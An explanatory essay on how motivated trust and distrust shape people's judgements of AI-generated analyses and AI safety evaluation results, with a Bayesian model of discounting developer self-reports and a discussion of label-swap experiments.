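# Motivated trust and distrust of AI-generated analyses, and how to correct them

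## Trust, motives and bias: what the terms mean

Motivated trust is accepting a claim more readily than the evidence warrants because one wants the claim or its source to be right. Motivated distrust is rejecting a claim more readily than the evidence warrants because one wants the claim or its source to be wrong. Both can affect how people judge an AI-generated analysis (a text, score or recommendation produced by an AI system) or an AI evaluation result (a published finding about what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves). The system usually comes from a company, and readers may have strong views about that company's politics, country or commercial motives. Those views may bear on whether the claim is true, or they may only make the reader want it to be true or false.

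Suppose a hospital wants to connect an automated booking agent to its patient records and asks an AI system for a safety analysis. In two pages, the system reports that the agent handled 400 simulated requests with two errors, both harmless, and concludes that the connection is safe as long as a member of staff approves every change to a record. In one line on the second page, the system mentions that none of the 400 requests imitated someone trying to trick the agent. The hospital gives the analysis to two evaluators, the people who must decide whether to believe it. Their copies are identical except that Ruth's carries the name of a developer she admires and Daniel's carries the name of one he dislikes. Ruth accepts the analysis and Daniel rejects it.

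The source label is the name on the copy, and the label gap is the difference in acceptance of identical material under two labels. Comparing Ruth with Daniel can't establish a gap, because Daniel may be strict with everybody. A gap has to be calculated from many judgements. Even a well-measured gap doesn't show whether Ruth or Daniel is wrong about the booking agent.

### Trust and reliance

Ruth's good opinion of the developer is trust, while her signing the approval form is reliance. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on other things besides trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

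People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who said they trusted human teaching assistants more than AI systems but took their questions to the AI because they were afraid of looking stupid in front of a person. One student called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because there was no other option at two in the morning. The interviews show that this can happen, but with only eight, they provide little evidence of how often it does. Daniel could easily be in the same position. If the hospital has a deadline and no other analysis, he may sign the form without trusting the developer any more than before.

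So a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of what people accepted, but that record alone doesn't show whether they were right to accept it or whether the advice influenced them. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills refused automated controllers that could have helped them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the accuracy of the advice and on the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person and a system may have agreed from the start. If Ruth had already decided to approve the connection, her signature is not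 evidence that the two pages influenced her.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

What is Ruth's good opinion made of? The usual answer comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. They trace that willingness to three perceptions:

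- **Ability** is skill within some particular domain. A firm that builds excellent translation software has not thereby shown that its systems can assess hospital safety.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is adherence to a set of principles that you find acceptable.

Under the last clause of the definition of integrity, a company that consistently pursues profit at all costs has integrity only if the person judging it approves of that principle. Ruth and Daniel may therefore disagree about a developer's integrity because they hold different values, without either of them having a fact wrong. That disagreement is legitimate, but it has little to do with whether the agent made two errors in 400 requests.

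Mayer and colleagues wrote about one person's trust in another inside an organisation, and warned that their propositions might not apply to other relationships. People do seem to distinguish between ability, integrity and benevolence when they judge software. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines and asked them to rate it on each. On a seven-point scale, the assistant averaged 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. Participants who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent, but they did not reliably rate it higher for ability or integrity once the analysis controlled for how intelligent they thought it was. It's not obvious what people mean when they rate software's benevolence, and some may be thinking of the company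 behind it.

Perceived competence appears to matter most for trust in AI and reliance on it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38 and 44 percent of participants in each condition switched from approval to rejection after a conversation with an AI system, and trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted reliance. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04). *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label about 230,000 Reddit posts. It found competence as a ground of trust in 70,851 posts, benevolence in 21,887 and integrity in 8,480, though the integrity count is less reliable because the models identified integrity poorly. Personal experience was the main reason for both trust and distrust, but posts expressing distrust cited the companies responsible more often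 than posts expressing trust did.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues also follow earlier theory in treating distrust as more than a lack of trust. An evaluator who has never heard of the developer has no particular reason to rely on it. Daniel distrusts the developer, because he expects it to mislead him and will read the two pages looking for where it does.

Some of this comes from the reader rather than the developer. Mayer and colleagues add a general propensity to trust, a stable trait that should matter most before a person knows anything about the other party. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found this trait did not predict reliance on AI advice.

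### Motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments on how wishes affect thinking and distinguished two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Someone can have both goals at once. Ruth, for example, may sincerely want patients to be safe and also want her favourite developer to come out well.

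Kunda argues that people with a directional goal draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias arises because they search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. If asked, Daniel will sincerely say that he rejected the analysis because it tested no hostile requests, which is a real weakness. Ruth read the same line and treated it as something to test later.

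Experiments support both halves of this account, the search and the scrutiny. In one study that Kunda describes, participants who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more times they had been introverted, and in another, such participants recalled them faster. In the best-known experiment on scrutiny, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side criticised the methods of the unwelcome study more severely, on respectable grounds such as sample size and missing controls, and ended up more extreme than it began. Sherman and Kunda (1989) similarly found that readers with a reason to disbelieve a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease listed fewer strengths in its method.

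Those same readers still rated the strong parts of the method above the weak parts. Kunda emphasises this and a finding from the capital punishment experiment. After reading a single study, and before receiving any list of criticisms, participants moved towards its conclusion whichever side they had started on. People's wishes can move their beliefs only as far as seems plausible to them. If the two pages had claimed that 400 minus two is 300, Ruth would presumably have noticed too. Bias can have the most effect where people have to judge the evidence, as they do with a missing type of test.

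A serious objection, which psychologists pressed hard in the 1970s, is that perhaps nobody in these experiments was reasoning from a wish. A supporter of capital punishment who already believes that it deters crime has some reason to find a contrary study less plausible, just as a physicist has reason to doubt a report of perpetual motion. Kunda concedes that most of the studies of how people evaluate research are open to this reading, but she points to the few that tried to control for prior belief. In her own study (1987), participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine. This is decent evidence that wishes matter in addition to beliefs,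 but it doesn't help much in judging an individual. If Daniel's developer has twice published misleading safety claims, his suspicion may be an ordinary inference from its record, yet an observer couldn't tell it from spite. A label gap alone is therefore never proof of motivated distrust.

Accuracy goals improve reasoning in many of the experiments. People relied less on first impressions and stereotypes when they knew, before seeing the material, that they would have to justify their judgements. Telling them afterwards made no difference. But thinking harder does not always reduce bias. In a study of proposals to raise the drinking age, the participants who cared most about the issue thought about the arguments more thoroughly and were also more partisan about them.

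### Group bias and attribution bias

Group bias is favouring one's own side, whether the side is a party, a country or a camp in the argument over AI. It is an obvious source of directional goals, and it can also affect the grounds of trust. Mayer and colleagues note that an employee who finds that a new supervisor shares his or her attitudes will see that supervisor as more benevolent. Lee and See report a similar effect with software: dominant users preferred a program that phrased its advice as "You should definitely do this", and submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Neither finding concerns party or nation, but they show that likeness can increase goodwill without any change in the quality of the advice. If Ruth admires her developer because its founders vote as she does, her admiration is not evidence about the booking agent.

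Attribution bias affects how people explain conduct. A motive attribution is an inference about why a developer said or did something. One way people get these inferences wrong is the correspondence bias, also called the fundamental attribution error, in which they read conduct as a sign of character and neglect the circumstances. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose decision contradicts his earlier ones. Employees doubt his integrity until they learn that he was following orders. The bias can shrink when people think carefully. Kunda cites an experiment by Tetlock (1985) in which participants who expected to justify their views drew weaker conclusions than other participants about a person's character when that person had little choice about how to act. They judged as firmly as the others when the person had acted freely, so they were not merely being cautious.

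The other pattern is to assume self-interest in opponents and principle in friends. Suppose both developers' insurers require them to attach the same notice to their systems, disclaiming liability for safety analyses. Daniel reads the notice as proof that the company cares only about money. Ruth reads her developer's notice as a sign of modesty about what AI can do. Daniel can reasonably think that a company wants money, but he would be mistaken to apply that thought to only one of two companies in the same position, and to overlook the insurers' role in both cases.

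### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to accept sound analyses and reject flawed ones. It is easy to confuse with strictness. Suppose Ruth reads twenty analyses from the developer she admires, ten sound and ten flawed. She accepts nine of the sound ones and six of the flawed ones, so she judges thirteen correctly. Then a scandal turns her against the company. Of twenty more analyses, again half sound and half flawed, she accepts four sound ones and one flawed one. She now accepts five analyses instead of fifteen but still judges thirteen correctly, so her discrimination has not changed. She has gone from over-reliance to under-reliance. Counting only the flawed analyses she accepted would make this look like a great improvement, because that number fell from six to one.

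Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove correct. If Ruth says each time that she is 90 percent sure but is right thirteen times out of twenty, or 65 percent of the time, she is badly overconfident. She could fix this by saying "65 percent", without getting any better at telling sound analyses from flawed ones. Lee and See use "calibration" a little differently, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call the counterpart of discrimination "resolution", meaning how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who gives every analysis from a disliked developer the same low mark has very little resolution.

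### Analyses and evaluation results

These errors can affect both AI-generated analyses and AI evaluation results, but the developer's role differs between the two. In the hospital case, the developer built the system that wrote the analysis. Nobody at the company chose the 400 requests or wrote the line on the second page, and probably nobody there knows that the analysis exists. The company's motives could still have influenced the analysis through the way it trained the system, and this would be more worrying if the company or a competitor had made the booking agent. But that influence would be indirect, and the evaluator can read the whole argument.

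Now suppose the same developer publishes two pages stating that its newest model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests. Here the developer may be the author. In that case it picked the requests, decided what counted as a refusal, chose to publish, and gains if readers believe the figure. Mayer and colleagues cite early research on persuasion in which a party with something to gain by lying seemed less trustworthy, which applies directly here. Readers may also be unable to repeat the test. When an outside tester publishes the result, the tester is the author and the developer is the subject. An evaluator then has to consider both, because the developer may have paid for the work or controlled access to the model. Daniel's dislike is no better a reason here than it was in the hospital case. But a reader has more reason to give some weight to the developer's identity when the developer awarded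 itself the score, and the proper weight depends on how often claims from such a source turn out to be true.

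## Deciding how much the developer should count

Suppose a developer tests its newest model and reports that it is safe. A reader who doubts the company's honesty should believe this less than a reader who doesn't. If each reader can put a number on their doubt, a short calculation gives the size of the difference. Nobody knows that number exactly, but a rough estimate is still useful because it sets limits on what distrust of a developer can justify.

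### The arithmetic of suspicion

This first calculation leaves out the developer. Suppose a safety test returns "safe" for 90 percent of safe systems (a = 0.9) and 20 percent of unsafe ones (b = 0.2). The likelihood ratio, a/b = 4.5, measures how strongly a result of "safe" favours safety. A reader multiplies their prior odds that the system is safe by this ratio, so someone who started at even odds ends at 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent.

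Now let m be the chance that the developer reports "safe" whatever the result. A safe system can then get a favourable report in two ways. Either the developer ignores the test, with probability m, or it passes on a good result, with probability (1 − m)a. The same reasoning with b covers an unsafe system, so the likelihood ratio of a favourable report becomes

(m + (1 − m)a) / (m + (1 − m)b)

| m | Likelihood ratio of a "safe" report | Chance that the system is safe, from even odds |
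|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even slight suspicion of the developer makes a favourable report much weaker evidence that a system is safe. When m rises from 0 to 0.1, an unsafe system's chance of a favourable report rises from 20 to 28 percent, while a safe system's rises only from 90 to 91 percent. The ratio of the safe system's chance to the unsafe system's therefore falls by more than a quarter, from 4.5 to 3.25.

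A developer can have a high m without telling an outright lie. Overriding a test that the model passed changes nothing, so m amounts to the share of failed tests that the developer would turn into passes. The developer could do that by rewriting the conclusion or by quietly rerunning the test until the model passed.

A test that was too easy should be counted in b instead. None of the 400 requests in the hospital analysis imitated an attacker, which might raise b from 0.2 to 0.6. That would cut the ratio to 1.5 even if everyone was honest. Daniel can reasonably make that deduction, but he would be making it twice if he also raised m, unless he has some reason to think that someone left the hostile requests out on purpose.

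The best source for a value of m is the developer's record. Suppose ten of its earlier systems turned out to be unsafe. With b at 0.2, an honest developer would have reported about two of them as safe. If this one reported six, m is about 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This estimate is rough because ten systems is a small sample. A list of scandals isn't enough to estimate m. If Daniel knows only that his developer wrongly called two systems safe, he can't set m until he learns how many unsafe systems it could have misreported. Two out of ten would be no worse than the test's own error rate.

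### The limits of distrust

Because a is larger than b, the ratio can't fall below 1. Even a reader who is certain that the developer would have reported "safe" regardless ends up where he or she started. If Daniel reads a favourable report and thinks "they would say that", he has a reason to learn nothing from it, but he would be wrong to come away more convinced of the danger than he was before.

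Daniel could treat a favourable report as evidence of danger only if he believed that the developer overrides its tests much more often when the system is unsafe. If the developer never interfered with the tests of safe systems, it would have to override more than seven in eight of the failed tests of unsafe ones before a report of "safe" counted against safety. A company might do that if it knew about the danger from another source, but that is a specific accusation and needs its own evidence.

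On these assumptions, a developer's bias in its own favour makes its unfavourable reports rarer but doesn't weaken them as evidence. The developer reports "unsafe" only when passing on a real result, which happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − a) for a safe system and (1 − m)(1 − b) for an unsafe one. In the ratio of the two, 1 − m cancels, leaving (1 − a)/(1 − b), or 0.125, for any m below 1. (At m = 1 the developer never publishes such a report.) A reader who started at even odds should now put the probability that the system is safe at 11 percent. Someone who dismisses the company's good news because of this bias should therefore still give its bad news full weight.

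This reasoning assumes that the reader knows which result the developer would prefer to report, and the reader may not. The company might gain from appearing to have built something dangerously powerful, as people suspect when they read danger warnings as advertising. If there is a 50 percent chance that it would report "unsafe" whatever the result, and no chance that it would fake a "safe", then the likelihood ratio for the unfavourable report weakens from 0.125 to 0.61, while the ratio for the favourable one stays at 4.5. A reader who doesn't know which result the developer prefers should discount both kinds of report. With a 25 percent chance of faking each way, the ratios are 2 for a favourable report and 0.46 for an unfavourable one, so both are still somewhat informative.

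A reader who decides which way the developer is biased only after seeing its report can explain away any finding. If he dismisses both reassurances and warnings as salesmanship, he can't learn anything from the developer. Dismissing both completely makes sense only if the company's test results never influence what it publishes.

### Motive or prior belief

If Ruth sets m at 0 and Daniel sets it at 0.5, the same favourable report moves Ruth from even odds to 82 percent and Daniel from even odds to 61 percent. A hospital that required 75 percent would get an acceptance from Ruth and a rejection from Daniel. An experimenter who saw many such pairs would record a label gap, even though each reader followed the formula exactly. Political bias researchers have argued for decades about whether gaps like this come from people's wishes or from their different starting beliefs.

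Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experiments often can't show whether reasoning is politically motivated. In one, researchers present identical methods as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, much as in the capital punishment experiment. In the other, they attribute identical information to either a friendly or a hostile party. Both change what participants want to be true, but they also change other things that affect reasoning. For example, a party label may alter how competent the source seems, and people can respond to that without being swayed by what they want to be true. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace to Koehler (1993) and Druckman and McGrath (2019) a similar worry that wishes and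 earlier evidence can produce the same response to new information.

Ditto (2019) defends the motivated reading by arguing that the studies at issue were the ones least open to a Bayesian explanation (one in which people update correctly from different priors) and that most scientists and lay people regard them as demonstrations of bias. Looking at the least vulnerable studies is reasonable, but the appeal to common opinion doesn't add much, since agreement about how to read an ambiguous experiment doesn't make it less ambiguous.

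Some gaps look hard to explain by distrust of a source. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans the same small declines in unemployment and inflation, with a question that mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the changes 5.2 to 9.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the opposing party. Because the figures were identical, a sensible choice of m can't easily explain the difference, although some respondents may have been cheering for their side rather than reporting a belief.

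The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* describes motivated reasoning as weighting evidence to serve some outside goal, and distinguishes it from letting one's existing opinion decide how much weight new evidence gets. Someone whose opinion entirely decided that weight would never change position, however valid the evidence. Daniel would be letting his opinion decide if he read the verdict first and then picked whichever value of m in the formula left his opinion of the model unchanged.

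### Experiments that separate the two

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) gave people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. For instance, he told participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008 and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower. The message came from one of two sources picked at random, one always truthful and one always false, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the truthful one. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, neither message should have affected that estimate.

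Roughly 900 Americans who preferred one party to the other thought, on average, that a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful when it suited their party than when it suited the other. The effect was statistically clear on eight of the nine political topics, and ratings on neutral topics fell in between. Participants even trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. This happened even though accurate answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus. Thaler got the same results from a new sample a year later.

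This is good evidence of motivated reasoning about a source's honesty, which is the quantity that matters here. Thaler's participants inferred it from whether they liked the source's message. A nine-point effect is moderate, though, and real reports are seldom a single word from a source that is always right or always wrong.

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they varied the order in which people receive it. A rational reader who learns two facts should reach the same final belief whichever comes first. But someone who filters arguments to suit a party can't start filtering until they know which party is involved. In the first experiment, 1,500 Americans considered six ballot propositions. Each had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either kind of endorsement. Some participants saw the endorsements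 before reading a reason for or against the proposition, and others saw them after.

Endorsement by a participant's own party, rather than the other party, raised support by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one. The endorsement had no greater effect when it came before the reason, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an extra effect of much more than one point. The endorsement therefore changed support substantially without any sign that it distorted how people read the argument.

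The second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left party out and told participants to write an argument for or against each proposition. Those who had to argue in favour were 7.1 points more supportive afterwards than those who had to argue against, even when they learned their side only after reading the information. Learning their side beforehand added another 4.7 points. An organisation can act on this fairly easily. If someone has to argue for or against buying a system, a different person should judge the safety report, or the advocate should at least read it before learning which side to argue.

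It isn't clear why Thaler found partisan motives and Little and Nunnari didn't. Subject matter may be part of the reason, since Thaler asked about crime, immigration and racial discrimination, while the propositions weren't strongly partisan. The order test also can't detect a wish that has already shaped someone's prior belief but doesn't affect how they handle new information, and Little and Nunnari acknowledge that almost no design will reveal it. Daniel could have settled on m = 0.5 out of spite years ago and still pass their test.

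### Dislike, or a wrong belief about competence

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, asked whether people discount advice from the other political party because they find it unpleasant to take or because they sincerely think it is worse. The researchers recruited 3,206 Americans, half left-leaning Democrats and half right-leaning Republicans, and gave them ten headlines with little or no political content, such as a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. Participants rated how true each headline was on a seven-point scale, saw an adviser's rating, and then rated the headline again. They also learned whether the adviser had voted for Trump or Biden.

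The advice was the same in both cases and always matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers. That rating also earned the most money, so participants could only lose by ignoring the advice. For half of them, the second rating was worth at most one cent. For the others, it was worth up to $10, falling to $8 for an error of one point, $2 for an error of two and nothing for a larger error. The chance to earn $10 should persuade someone who knows the advice is good but hates taking it from a Trump voter, while someone who honestly believes that Trump voters are poor judges of headlines has no reason to behave differently.

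By Zhang and Rand's measure, Democrats with one cent at stake moved 68.9 percent less towards the advice when it came from a Republican. Republicans showed no significant difference between advisers. Raising the stakes to $10 did not reduce the Democrats' bias (the interaction was 0.004, p = 0.51). Zhang and Rand also asked which party's voters had done better at the task in an earlier study. Democrats strongly favoured their own side, and offering $10 for a correct answer did not change this. Their belief was wrong, since both parties' errors averaged 2.05 points before they saw any advice.

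Zhang and Rand had expected the money to reduce the bias, and they conclude that sincere but mistaken beliefs explain the bias better than dislike does. They concede that $10 may not have been enough, and that their participants came from online panels that lean left. The timing may also matter, because recruitment began on January 12, 2021, six days after the attack on the US Capitol, when Democrats had new reasons to think badly of Trump voters.

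A larger problem is that financial incentives can only expose people who know they are giving up accuracy. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoners don't know they are doing this, so they would bet on their conclusions. Thaler's participants stayed biased even with money at stake. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against conscious spite, but it doesn't show how Democrats came to think so poorly of Republicans' judgement. Zhang and Rand acknowledge that wishes may have helped form that belief.

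The choice of remedy may depend less on where a belief came from than on whether people will give it up. Participants who heard that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 sampled pairs moved about 19 percentage points in its favour. This is encouraging for attempts to teach evaluators a source's reliability through feedback, although Zhang and Rand did not test whether these people then took more of the other party's advice. If Daniel sincerely believes that m is 0.5, a bonus for correct verdicts gives him no reason to change his mind, but a list of the developer's past safety claims, set beside what outsiders later found, might give him one. The same list could be just as useful to Ruth, whose m of 0 is implausible for any company that grades its own product.

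### Writing the number down first

An evaluator should therefore write down m, and the reasons for it, before reading the report. The easiest way to estimate m is to ask how many out of ten failed tests this developer would have published as passes. The reasons should be ones a colleague could check, such as the developer's record of earlier claims, who ran the test, and whether anyone else can repeat it. The evaluator should also note which result the developer would prefer to publish. Kunda's review suggests that the evaluator should know from the start that a colleague will ask for the reasons.

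Writing m down early guards against the error that Thaler measured and also prevents an arithmetic mistake. For example, a reader might be 90 percent sure that a model is unsafe and set m at 0.5, meaning an even chance that the company always overrides its tests or never does. If the company then reports that the model is safe, dishonesty becomes more likely, and the chance that the company always overrides its tests rises to 79 percent. This new value of m applies to the company's next report. For the current report, the original 0.5 already allows for dishonesty and gives the model a 15 percent chance of being safe. Replacing it with 0.79 would count the surprise twice and wrongly lower that chance to 12 percent.

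Details in the report can still justify changing m. If an appendix shows that the developer ran the test five times and published only the fifth result, the evaluator should raise m and note which passage prompted the change.

There is some evidence that clever evaluators will not use all this to justify the answer they wanted. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark, and those who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark. This result is more hopeful than that of the drinking-age study, where careful thought was associated with partisanship.

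After writing down m, evaluators should ask whether they would give the same number to a developer they like. Suppose Daniel has written 0.5 and admits that he would have given 0.1 to a company he admires. Starting from even odds, the same favourable report would take him to 61 percent with an m of 0.5 and 76 percent with an m of 0.1. If he can point to a difference in the two companies' records, or in who ran their tests, he can keep both numbers. If he finds only that he prefers one company's founders, he should use a single number for both. He can't tell from this comparison which number is right, since he may have been too hard on one company or too easy on the other. To find out, he will have to check how each company's past claims turned out.

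## Measuring how far a source label moves a judgement

Daniel can ask himself whether he would give the same number to a company he likes, but his sincere answer may be wrong. A label-swap test doesn't rely on his answer. An organiser gives many evaluators the same analyses under randomly assigned names and compares what they accept under each name.

### Running a label-swap test

The organiser needs analyses that are definitely sound or definitely flawed, because without right answers they can measure a gap but can't tell who is making mistakes. One way to get such analyses is to write them in pairs. For the booking agent, the sound version might report 400 simulated requests, 100 of them from someone trying to trick the agent. The flawed version might leave out the hostile requests and reach the same conclusion. Specialists who haven't seen any label should check every analysis, and the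 organiser should drop any the specialists disagree about.

Each analysis should also contain the evidence a reader needs to judge it, so that the developer's name adds little information. If the analysis only states a claim, a difference in judgements between labels may reflect nothing worse than different estimates of the company's honesty.

A computer then assigns the labels at random, so that some evaluators see one developer's name, some see another's, and some see no name. The wording, length and layout stay the same. The no-label group helps to show which name affects judgements. If evaluators accept 70 percent of analyses under the first name and 40 percent under the second, an unlabelled rate of 70 percent suggests that the second name lowers acceptance, while an unlabelled rate of 40 percent suggests that the first raises it.

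After the last judgement, the organiser asks evaluators which source they saw. If most of them can't say, finding no gap between the groups is very weak evidence that the label has no effect. The main comparison should still include people who answered wrongly, because some labels are easier to notice or believe than others, and dropping these people would make the groups differ in more than the label. The organiser should decide whom to include, which measure is the main one and how many evaluators to recruit before collecting any data. Otherwise the organiser could easily try acceptance, confidence and trust in turn and report whichever shows a gap.

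How many evaluators does this take? Suppose each gives a single score, and a label shifts the average score by 0.2 standard deviations. (If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is five points.) For an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

or about 390 evaluators. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. Real labels can have effects of about this size. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts containing AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. With only 100 people per arm and one score each, an experimenter could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 0.4.

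### Why closing the gap is not enough

Suppose evaluators read equal numbers of sound and flawed analyses. When the analyses carry the name of a developer they like, they accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 50 percent of the flawed ones, or 70 percent overall. When the analyses carry the name of a developer they dislike, they accept 60 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the flawed ones, or 40 percent overall. The label gap is 30 points, even though the evaluators judge 70 percent of the analyses correctly under both names.

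Over-reliance is the share of flawed analyses that evaluators accept, under-reliance is the share of sound analyses that they reject, and discrimination is the acceptance rate for sound analyses minus the rate for flawed ones. The table also includes two possible corrections. A general warning to be careful with AI lowers every acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, while a better correction produces the same rates under both names.

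| Condition | Sound accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, liked name | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 70% |
| No correction, disliked name | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points | 70% |
| General warning, liked name | 70% | 30% | 30% | 40 points | 70% |
| General warning, disliked name | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 points | 70% |
| Better correction, either name | 80% | 30% | 20% | 50 points | 75% |

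The warning makes evaluators stricter without making them more accurate, as the scandal did to Ruth when it turned her against her developer. The gap is still 30 points, and evaluators now reject most of the sound analyses that carry the disliked name. The better correction closes the gap and raises accuracy to 75 percent.

Closing the label gap would not be enough by itself, because evaluators who reject everything have no gap and are right only half the time. If a correction made people accept 75 percent of sound analyses and 35 percent of flawed ones under both names, it would remove the gap without making the hospital's decisions more accurate. That might still be worth doing in fairness to the developers.

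Accuracy also depends on the share of analyses that are sound. If four in five were sound, the same uncorrected evaluators would be right 82 percent of the time under the liked name and 64 percent under the disliked one. If four in five were flawed, the figures would be 58 and 76 percent. An organiser should therefore report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so that a hospital can decide how much worse it is to approve a dangerous connection than to refuse a safe one.

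The choice of measure can also affect the result, which is another reason to name the measure in advance. Psychologists often calculate discrimination as d′, which converts each acceptance rate to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. By that measure, the uncorrected evaluators discriminate slightly better under the liked name (1.28 against 1.09), although the simple difference in acceptance rates is 40 points under both names.

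An organiser who wants to know whether an analysis changed anyone's mind should record each evaluator's view before and after they read it, because these rates don't measure that.

To test a correction, the organiser should randomly decide who receives it and randomly assign both names within each group. Everybody should then judge analyses they haven't seen before. A correction works if it narrows the gap and improves discrimination, or at least doesn't worsen it. Showing this takes many people because the organiser has to compare two gaps, each with its own sampling error. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap takes about 785 evaluators in each of the four groups. If the original gap was only 0.2 and the correction halved it, the number rises to about 3,140 per group. A small trial may therefore find no significant effect even if the correction worked.

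### How a human label protects bad arguments

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this one in *Label Over Logic?*, but their labels described human and AI authorship instead of naming companies. They divided 505 Americans into five arms of about 100 each. Participants in four arms were told that the comments they read came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. Those in the fifth were told nothing about the source. People using AI assistance had written all the comments, as the researchers explained to participants afterwards.

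Each participant read 32 comments on news stories about fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and culture. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One example was the argument that Nepal should keep its traditional fear of snakes because that fear had saved lives for so long. The researchers rotated the material so that some participants saw a story with a fallacious comment and others saw the same story with a sound one. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

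Fallacies suit this kind of test because someone with a low opinion of AI may reasonably doubt a fact that an AI system reports, but whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote the argument.

| Source label | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 1.29 |
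| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.49 |

The human label raised the rating of fallacies by almost a full point over no label, while the AI label barely changed it (p = 0.52). Ratings of sound comments hardly varied. The human label therefore reduced the difference between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments by more than two-thirds, unlike the name in the invented example, which made people stricter or more lenient without changing how well they told good from bad.

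People who saw the AI label were no harsher than people who saw no label, so the gap between 3.35 and 2.53 came from undue trust in the human label. Without the unlabelled arm, a reader might mistake that gap for prejudice against AI. A campaign to make people less suspicious of AI would not have addressed the error. If the researchers had used only sound comments, they would have found no label effect on logic ratings.

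Participants were about equally confident in every arm, whether the comment was sound or fallacious, with averages between about 3.8 and 3.95 out of 5. But their trust in the commenter differed, at 3.69 under the human label, 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 with no label.

At the end, 82.2 percent of participants correctly identified the label they had seen. Only 67.3 percent of those shown "AI with human assistance" did so, because some confused it with "human with AI assistance". But the ratings of logic showed the same pattern among the 415 participants who answered correctly. In their own words, participants tended to describe "human with AI assistance" as human ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" as AI ideas that a person had checked. If that is how people read such labels, putting a doctor's name first on the hospital's two pages might be enough to protect a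 bad argument from criticism.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that the human labels encouraged people to judge by the source instead of the reasoning. Participants in the two human-led arms finished faster, in about 25 minutes instead of 28. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since people may also read faster when they see less to object to. It's also odd that unlabelled comments fared so badly, since many readers would presumably assume that a person wrote a comment on a news story.

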